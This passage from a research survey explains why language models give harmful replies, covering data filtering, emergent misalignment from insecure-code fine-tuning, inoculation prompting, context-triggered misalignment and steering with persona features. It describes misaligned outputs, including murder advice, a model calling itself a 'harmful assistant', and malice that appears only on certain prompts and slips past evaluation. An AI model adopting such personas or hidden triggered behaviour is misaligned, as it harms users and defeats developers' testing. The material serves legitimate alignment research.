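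Andreas agrees with the critics about the model as a whole. He says his toy network is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, since it doesn't hold the same beliefs from one article to the next. But he disagrees with them about individual texts, because the network learned to write coherent articles even though the encyclopedia as a whole was as incoherent as the critics say the web is.

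The two positions explain different parts of a targeted harmful reply. The critics can explain how a message nobody meant might still frighten someone. Readers assume an intention behind any sentence addressed to them, even when there is none. But a general claim that models lack meaning gives no reason to expect that mentioning a Professor Smith will make answers to unrelated questions more truthful. A critic could reply that this, too, is only a pattern in the form of language. If so, the pattern includes what the speaker wants and what the listener knows, and the two sides have little left to disagree about when predicting the next reply.

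The agent-modelling account does better at explaining the content of a reply, but it is too easy to apply afterwards because almost any text fits some character. Once Gemini had written its message, one could say that it was playing a hostile character. That explains why such a character was available and why the hostility lasted for ten sentences, but not why the character appeared in response to a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents. Getting evidence about causes requires changing what a model reads and seeing what happens.

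### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Much of the harmful writing in pretraining text also makes a model useful, so filtering it out would make the model less useful. Earlier in Reddy's session, Gemini had explained how to recognise elder abuse. To do this, a model must represent, in some form, what intimidation sounds like and how it affects people, and it could use the same representation to write an intimidating message. Likewise, a model that can warn a customer about a fraudulent email can roughly predict what the fraudster would write next.

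Filtering can still work for specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to keep some of the models ignorant of biology that could be relevant to weapons, and used fairly harmless expert questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Their filter searched every document for listed technical terms. The stricter version removed documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

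The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers one at a time, but their general abilities showed no decline. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they had not caught up with the unfiltered model. Because the models differed in little besides the filtered text, the experiment is good evidence that the unfiltered model's knowledge came from that text.

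When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models still used it without difficulty. The filter had removed facts but not the models' ability to use them.

Filtering also works less well on a model's tendencies than on its technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than the unfiltered ones. The researchers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think that this applies to tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, and not to technical facts that appear in only a few documents. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the Gemini case, because telling someone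 that they are a burden on society takes no expertise and a filter for specialised knowledge would not have removed that ability.

### Changing the stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training text says about AI. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others of the same size. For one, they removed most writing about AI from the training text, including fiction about hostile machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus many invented news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

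The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

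| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents (per cent) | Harmful choices, scenarios without (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

These figures differ from misalignment rates for free-form answers because the model had to pick one of two options and so couldn't produce nonsense. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful option half the time. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent therefore brings the model to about chance, which is weak evidence that the bad stories gave it a preference for harm, and the effect did not spread to the other scenarios. The good stories had a much larger effect, which did spread, and they worked better than removing the bad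 stories. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good stories the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about such dilemmas.

The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data, so the study supports a causal link between that text and their choices. But the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition, which weakens this support. Nobody knows how much the figures would vary by chance between runs. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two described actions is very different from writing advice to a troubled user.

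Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, first on over two million example conversations and then on preferred answers. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the good stories. The model trained on the bad stories throughout pretraining now chose harm less often than the baseline. This may be because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. But when the researchers added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in harmful choices remained after post-training.

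A smaller experiment suggests that such effects can also be fragile. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues used around a thousand times as much invented text, which may be why their effect lasted longer.

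However, when Tice and colleagues tested whether the good stories also helped these models resist emergent misalignment, they found no benefit.

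## Why can training on one kind of bad answer make a model's advice broadly malicious?

The most likely explanation for emergent misalignment is that a bad answer is evidence about the kind of person who would give it, and fine-tuning on such answers makes the model more likely to write like that kind of person on other topics too. Experiments support this fairly well, but some results don't fit, and at least two other explanations account for much of the same evidence.

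### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the replies contained no comment or warning. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also let anyone on the computer alter the copy. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests.

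The researchers then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming. In six, they asked what it would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, what it thought about gender roles, what philosophical thoughts it had about AIs, and how to make money quickly. In the other two, a user was bored or had had enough of their husband. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, gave them about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were harmful and coherent, and left out the incoherent ones.

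The harmful advice addressed each user's problem. The model suggested experimenting with old medicines as something for the bored user to do, and having the husband killed as a way out of the unhappy spouse's marriage. The fine-tuning examples consisted of programming requests and code, so the model must have learned to write such advice before fine-tuning, which then made it more likely to do so.

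*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment with six sets of tests and found more misalignment on all of them. The largest increase, 23 percentage points, was on a test of deception. This makes sense if the model learned something about the writer of the code, because handing over flawed code without mentioning the flaw is deceptive.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models that they had trained on other data.

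| What the user asked for in training | What the assistant wrote | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Code with an undisclosed flaw | Broad misalignment |
| The same ordinary code | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | No broad misalignment |
| Something harmful | The harmful help requested | No comparable misalignment |

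The secure-code result shows that fine-tuning on thousands of programming tasks does not by itself make a model malicious. Weakened safety training alone doesn't explain the malicious advice either. The models that learned to comply with harmful requests helped users who asked for something harmful, but they didn't volunteer harm to users who asked for something else. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave dangerous advice to people with innocent questions.

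In the most informative control, the user asked for the flaw, for example to teach a class about security. The assistant's code was the same as in the main experiment, but the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone cannot have caused the effect. The request changed the apparent reason for writing the code. Giving a flawed program to a teacher who wants one is helpful, but slipping the same flaw into a customer's program is either incompetent or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples causes the broad misalignment.

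Another of their experiments used training data that contained no advice and almost no language. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 14,927 responses. These often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then deleted the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the rest. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, most often when the questions followed the same format as the number exercises. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o had generated without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

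The effect does not depend on post-training either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they embedded the eight questions in a small web program. In this setting it often gave misaligned answers, and more often than the post-trained version of the same model. A base model trained on secure code rarely did. The exact rates should be read with caution, because it is hard to say where insecure code ends and harmful advice begins. For example, one answer was a line of code that would make a web page display an invitation to join a cult.

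This result also counts against an interpretation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which found that the initially best-aligned models deteriorated most and suggested that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment. Erosion may well contribute, but a base model has no post-training to erode. The link between undisclosed flaws and other kinds of harm seems to be present after pretraining, as one would expect if it came from human writing.

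### How general is the effect?

The 20 per cent figure comes from one model, trained on one dataset and tested on eight questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models. However, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open-weight (downloadable) models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of zero on the same eight questions. Training these models on incorrect financial advice produced a rate of 18 per cent.

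Despite the zero, Domingues and colleagues found in a much larger set of tests that the models gave more discriminatory answers after training on insecure code. But their results make it harder to claim that more capable models are always more susceptible. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in OpenAI's weaker models and the strongest effect in GPT-4.1, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models in their study changed least. One of these may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched.

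Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Working out who wrote the code

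A small calculation with invented numbers shows how flawed code could count as evidence of malice. Suppose fine-tuning updates a model's probabilities for what kind of writer the Assistant is, and the model can represent three kinds: a competent programmer, a careless one and a malicious one. Before fine-tuning, their probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The competent programmer leaves a hidden flaw in 1 per cent of programs, the careless one in 10 per cent and the malicious one in 80 per cent.

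Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each writer by the chance that this writer would produce the example:

P(writer | flaw) ∝ P(writer) × P(flaw | writer)

For one flawed program, the products are 0.0097 for the competent programmer, 0.002 for the careless one and 0.008 for the malicious one. Dividing each by their total, 0.0197, gives the new probabilities. The malicious programmer's probability rises from 1 per cent to 0.008 / 0.0197, or about 41 per cent. Each further flawed program multiplies the products by the same chances again.

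| Flawed programs seen | Competent (per cent) | Careless (per cent) | Malicious (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 49.2 | 10.2 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 95.6 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

One flaw in code could easily be an accident, since competent programmers are much more common than malicious ones. Three in a row almost rule that out. If the model then answers a question about boredom, it predicts what a malicious writer would suggest, and such a writer would give harmful advice on subjects other than programming too.

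Now suppose the user asked for the flaw. Each of the three programmers would supply it with the same probability, say 0.9. Multiplying every starting probability by 0.9 and dividing by the total leaves them all unchanged. The probability of the malicious programmer stays at 1 per cent, whether after three examples or 6,000. This matches what Betley and colleagues found on their ordinary questions.

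By the same reasoning, training on mistakes should not always make a model malicious. Suppose the flaws were typical beginner's errors, which the careless programmer made 80 per cent of the time and the malicious one 10 per cent. Three examples would make it 99.9 per cent likely that the programmer was careless, so the model should become sloppy instead of dangerous.

The calculation exaggerates the effect, though. It makes malice nearly certain after three examples, while GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the eight questions after 6,000. Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps and does not explicitly track possible explanations for the examples. When Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model throughout its training, the insecure-code and secure-code versions began to differ in the probability they gave to harmful answers only after about 40 steps, although their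 programming had diverged earlier.

It also leaves out a fourth possible writer, someone who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. This person would insert flaws as often as the thoroughly malicious programmer, so seeing more flawed programs would not help the model distinguish between them. If thoroughly malicious programmers were four times as common to begin with, they would remain four times as likely however many flawed programs the model saw. The inference can explain why the model stops writing as a competent and honest programmer, but it can explain broad malice only on the assumption that malice in one area usually goes with malice in others.

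### Giving the model another explanation

If bad answers cause harm by suggesting a bad character, then giving the model a different explanation for them should reduce that harm. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by adding an instruction to the training examples that requested the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when they tested the model. In a harmless demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

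For the insecure code, the added instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting model still wrote insecure code without the instruction, but it rarely gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The instruction also worked on two other sets of training data, one made up of answers that exploit loopholes in a scoring rule.

Telling a model to be malicious during training can keep it from becoming malicious when the instruction is absent, because the instruction already accounts for the flaw. In the example of the three programmers, the model without the instruction gives the first flawed program a probability of 0.0197, for a loss of 3.9. Suppose the instruction makes the malicious programmer 99 per cent likely for that example and leaves the rest to the competent one. The probability of the flaw rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.23. Tan and colleagues offer essentially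 this explanation, that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere.

The meaning of the instruction matters. Saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded instruction that mentioned writing code without mentioning errors did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish text in capitals. Starting the examples with "You are Bob" largely kept the model from picking up Spanish, so it must have used what it had learned about Bob. The equivalent instruction about Alice worked much less well, and the researchers do not know why.

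The results from the third set of training data are harder to explain by perceived intent. This set contained unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these harmless answers still made GPT-4.1 misaligned, and the instruction about being malicious largely prevented this. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even in these answers. That might be true if people with unpopular tastes in the pretraining text are often unpleasant in other ways, but it would need independent evidence, because otherwise any result could be explained by saying that the model "perceived" malice.

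### Malice that appears only in certain contexts

Later work found that training on requested insecure code can still cause misalignment when prompts resemble the training requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on that data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they presented each question as class material and added a note that it was for legitimate purposes, as in the training requests, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The effect was very small in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

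This should not have happened if requested flaws were no evidence of malice at all. Perhaps some of the requests looked like pretexts, which would make a programmer who complied look slightly suspicious too. Whatever the reason, the model had apparently learned to behave differently in different contexts.

Inoculation can leave a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious, then tested it with other instructions. Some harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be maximally truth-seeking, brought back misaligned answers, although they did not produce such answers in the original model. The training had apparently tied the malicious behaviour to instructions roughly like the one used in training, not only to its exact words.

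Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave some when the questions were set at sea. A user who was bored on a fishing trip received a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with none for a user who was bored on a road trip. Neither user had asked for a recipe, so the model had learned to be harmful more generally, but only when the conversation concerned fish or the sea.

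Developers can easily miss such behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When the model was told to write its answer inside a piece of code, the rate was 25 per cent. Training the model on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, but did not remove the effect completely. A model with this fault could behave well in testing and for most users, then turn hostile when given an unusual prompt. That would look like the Gemini incident, although there is no evidence that Gemini's training contained anything similar.

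### Explanations that don't need intent

In the 2026 paper *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues argue for a rival explanation, that models learn to be broadly misaligned more easily than they learn to be misaligned on a single task. To be harmful only in programming, a model has to change its behaviour there and keep it the same everywhere else, but training on insecure code never rewards it for staying the same elsewhere. If becoming harmful in general takes a smaller or simpler change to the weights, ordinary training will tend to reach that solution first.

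This would explain why a thoroughly malicious writer should be favoured over one who sabotages only code, which the calculation with three programmers left unexplained. It also fits the recipe experiment, where the harmless recipes made it useful to distinguish fish from other subjects, and the model learned to do so. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule for one set of training data. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. This is consistent with narrow solutions being hard to reach, though other schedules or data might have produced one.

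The other rival explanation is based on similarity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads most to questions that the model already represents as similar to its new training data. They recorded six post-trained models' activations on the training requests before further fine-tuning, and used the average as the centre of the training data. They then measured how far 822 prompts from real users lay from that centre, fine-tuned the models, and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful each answer was.

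Across 12 combinations of models and data, prompts closer to the centre received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. This is strong evidence that the spread isn't random, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment afterwards. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual answers, and reported the layer of each network with the best correlation. Many other layers showed the same pattern, though.

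Similarity also helps explain why format matters so much. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking help. Training on the code versions produced an average of 52.5 per cent less misalignment on the eight questions. These questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks, which may be one reason incorrect financial advice had more effect than insecure code on the models that Domingues and colleagues tested.

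Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the fine-tuned model has acquired a general evil persona. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the correlation between harm and distance from the training data averaged only −0.08. But for Olmo, one of the four models, it was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning on insecure code. And if a model can learn a malicious persona that appears only in some contexts, as the fish recipes suggest, harm should depend on similarity to the training data anyway. Researchers who favour the persona explanation also have evidence from inside the networks, where certain features appear to control personas.

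### How to tell the explanations apart

Similarity to the training requests cannot be the whole explanation, because the secure-code and insecure-code datasets contain the same 6,000 requests, yet only training on the insecure code makes the model's answers malicious. Li and colleagues measured distance from the requests, so by their measure the bored user's question is equally close to both datasets. Distance can predict which questions the training will affect, but the answers in the training data must determine whether the model's advice gets worse.

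The control with requested flaws is a harder case because the requests differ. A model might represent a request for insecure teaching material as further from everyday questions than a request for ordinary code. Measuring both distances in the model before fine-tuning would test this. If they were equal, similarity could not explain why training on unrequested flaws does so much more damage than training on requested ones.

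It is harder to separate the effect of apparent intent from the effect of how easy the examples are to learn, because a requested flaw is both innocent and predictable. A model that already writes insecure code when asked will learn little from more examples of it, whatever they imply about the writer. A better experiment would compare two sets of flawed programs written for the same requests, one with beginner's mistakes and the other with flaws that only a saboteur would be likely to insert. The researchers would need to choose examples to which the original model assigns equally low probability, so that training on either set tends to change its weights by a similar amount.

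If perceived intent matters, training on the saboteur's programs should produce much more malicious advice than training on the beginner's. If the model becomes broadly harmful mainly because that is an easy way to fit surprising answers, the two sets should have more similar effects. If similarity between requests is what matters, there should be no difference, because the requests would be identical. The recorder solos are a rough version of this test because the answers were odd but not malicious. They are some evidence against the intent explanation, but nobody had compared them with equally surprising answers that were malicious.

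Published results can't yet settle why this happens because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of code, data, models and training methods. An experiment to compare the explanations would have to use the same models and tests throughout, and repeat each training run several times, since even models trained on identical data can differ in how often they misbehave.

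## What inside the model switches harmful advice on?

Researchers have found features for hostile, manipulative and mocking speakers in several models. Strengthening just one of these features can make an ordinary assistant give harmful advice. At least some of them exist before anyone trains the model on bad answers. There is much less evidence that the features belong to a single, consistent evil character.

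### Finding the features that changed

A network processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer has its own list of activations. A single number in the list usually contributes to many concepts, so reading it directly reveals little. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few fixed directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

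Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 directions but uses only 64 for each token. Each direction is a possible feature, but the autoencoder doesn't label them, so researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

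At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. The bad answers were insecure code and incorrect advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The comparison had four steps:

1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and recorded the average strength of every feature in each model.
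2. They ranked the features by how much stronger they had become, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, then removed the most effective ones from the fine-tuned models. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

The third step is necessary because a feature can become stronger during training without affecting the advice. Ten features stood out, and Wang and colleagues named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. It was strongest in toxic speech by morally dubious characters and in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, often by telling it to play a character with no rules. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil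 character, and removing it from the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. The change in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm. One activated most strongly on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, and another on sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. People often write dangerous advice as a joke, and a model that has learned to write such advice can leave out the signs that it is a joke. Google's recommendation to eat rocks may have been a simple case of this.

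Many of the ten features track the character of a long stretch of text rather than particular words. This may be how a model keeps one tone throughout a reply.

The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire did reduce its accuracy. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

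The toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. A developer who reads only a model's answers could therefore miss an early stage of the problem.

### Starting from a trait

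Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method, developed by Runjin Chen and colleagues, that starts from a named trait and doesn't need an autoencoder. Given the word "evil" and a short definition, an automated procedure writes prompts that draw evil answers from a model and others that draw acceptable ones. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

v = average during evil answers − average during acceptable answers

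The researchers did the same for sycophancy (insincere flattery) and for making things up. Adding each vector to a small Qwen or Llama model produced the expected trait. When the model was about to give an evil answer, the "evil" vector was also active before the reply began. This suggests that the character of a reply can be partly settled before the model generates its first word. But the researchers had written instructions for this test that encouraged or discouraged the trait, so it doesn't show how often a model turns hostile after an ordinary question.

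Removing the vector after harmful training made the models better behaved but less capable. Adding it during training worked better, and the models usually stayed well behaved once the researchers stopped adding it. This works for much the same reason as Tan and colleagues' instruction to be malicious. With the vector added, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to change.

Anthropic also reports that persona vectors can predict which training data will cause a trait. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a case where this doesn't work. They took 12 facts about current events that Qwen3.6-27B already represented correctly, and produced two sets of training answers asserting the opposite of each fact. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they described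 to it a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

Answers written under instructions to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment than the other set for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both sets scored about equally bad on eight persona vectors. Measuring with the vectors showed that the answers were false, but not how much they would misalign the model.

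A better predictor was how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training. Among the models trained on answers written under orders, this had a 0.96 correlation with misalignment, excluding one fact that didn't fit. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. The result also fits the idea that training examples are evidence about their writer, since a false statement is a lie only if the writer believes it's false. But the correlation is based on too few facts to establish the cause.

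### One feature compared with fifty random ones

Perhaps almost any interference with a network would make it say terrible things. Researchers at the University of Bonn tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which applies the OpenAI method to four downloadable models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned a second copy on good answers about the same subject. They then calculated how much each feature differed between the two copies:

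Shift = average strength in the harmful copy − average strength in the good copy

Comparing two fine-tuned copies removes changes that come only from the subject, such as using more medical terms. The harmful copies had misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent on the eight standard questions, and the good copies never exceeded 0.5 per cent.

Most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection to harm. But in all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language, responding to a crisis and identifying as an assistant. This would be especially dangerous for a user in distress, because the model becomes more likely to manipulate them and less likely to comfort them.

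The researchers chose 126 promising features across the four models and added each of them to a well-behaved copy:

h′ = h + αd

Steering with about a fifth of the features produced answers that were both harmful and coherent. The most effective feature by far, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Adding it alone made 62 per cent of answers misaligned (149 of 240), and 23 answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model produced a misalignment rate of at most 35 per cent. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

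For comparison, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the 200 that had strengthened most. They tried several steering strengths for each feature and recorded its highest misalignment rate, ignoring strengths that made more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

| Model | Strongest chosen feature (per cent) | Average of chosen features (per cent) | Average of 50 random features (per cent) |
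|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0 | 4.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3 | 3.28 | 0.20 |

The table omits the 62 per cent figure because the researchers did not report a random test for Gemma 3, and because it would be unfair to compare one model's best feature with another model's average. In the last two columns, which can be compared fairly, the chosen features did 16 to 77 times as well as the random ones. Their averages are still low because most of the chosen features did nothing.

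Harmful training had already strengthened the random features too, which makes their failure more informative. Pushing the network in a direction that such training changes almost never produced coherent harm unless the direction also had the right kind of meaning.

Violent subject matter doesn't seem to be enough to switch on harmful advice. A feature in Gemma 3 that responds to talk of killing, including arguments for lethal force, reached only 12.5 per cent. The much more powerful feature represents an assistant that has agreed to be evil, which has more to do with who is speaking than with the subject.

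Removing features from the harmful copies gave less consistent results. Removing the same powerful feature from Gemma 3 cut its misalignment rate from 35 to 5 per cent after harmful medical training, but only from 25 to 16 per cent after harmful legal training. So a feature can be enough to produce harm without being the only way training produces it. Strengthening a good feature could also reduce misalignment. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical answers, adding a feature for claims to be an assistant lowered the rate from 23 to under 2 per cent.

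### Tracing the features to villains on the web

To find out where such features come from, the Bonn researchers measured 23 of them on a million web pages. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they used an open collection that probably has similar content. For each feature, they read the pages with the highest average activation.

Many of these pages described villains from fiction or role play, often characters who manipulate and dominate people. Others were first-person accounts of abuse, or reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The pages that activated the sarcasm features shared a mocking tone but no common subject. Much of the material came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters, so a good deal of it was not harmful in itself.

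The match between pages and features shows what the features respond to, which may not be what the models learned them from. To test whether the pages could cause misalignment, the researchers turned them into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human writing largely intact, and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. The highest misalignment rate was under 5 per cent, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. One Llama model gave incoherent answers 83 per cent of the time.

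They then had GPT-4o mini write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to about 10 per cent in both Gemma models, while fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Pairs inspired by random web pages had less effect, producing a rate of 4 per cent in Gemma 3 under the same settings. The villainous content therefore mattered, but apparently the model had to be trained on it in the form of an assistant's answers, or in the kind of prose that language models write. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

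*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* suggests that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant role instead of creating a new one. That would explain why reading about a villain has so little effect during fine-tuning. The model learns about the Assistant from manipulative answers to users' questions, but a story about a manipulative count only teaches it about that character. Wang and colleagues had also found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

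### Removing the persona before it can spread

If harmful training uses a persona the model already has, removing that persona from the activations should prevent broad misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A subspace consists of a set of directions and all their combinations.

Nadaf identified the subspace before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including programming and sports. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent expected for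 unrelated subspaces. Most of what they shared also lay outside a subspace for differences in writing style.

To remove the subspace, Nadaf subtracted the part of the activations that lay along each of its directions u:

h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − (u₂·h)u₂ − …

The term u·h measures how far the activations extend in the direction u. After the subtraction, the activations have no component in those directions for the network to use. Nadaf did this at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice, and separately tried adding the subspace to the original model.

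| Treatment | Misalignment rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0 |
| The same, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | up to 45.4 |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added | 0.0 |

As Nadaf added more of the subspace to the original model, the rate rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. The random direction, a kind of control that was missing for Gemma 3's most powerful feature, had no such effect.

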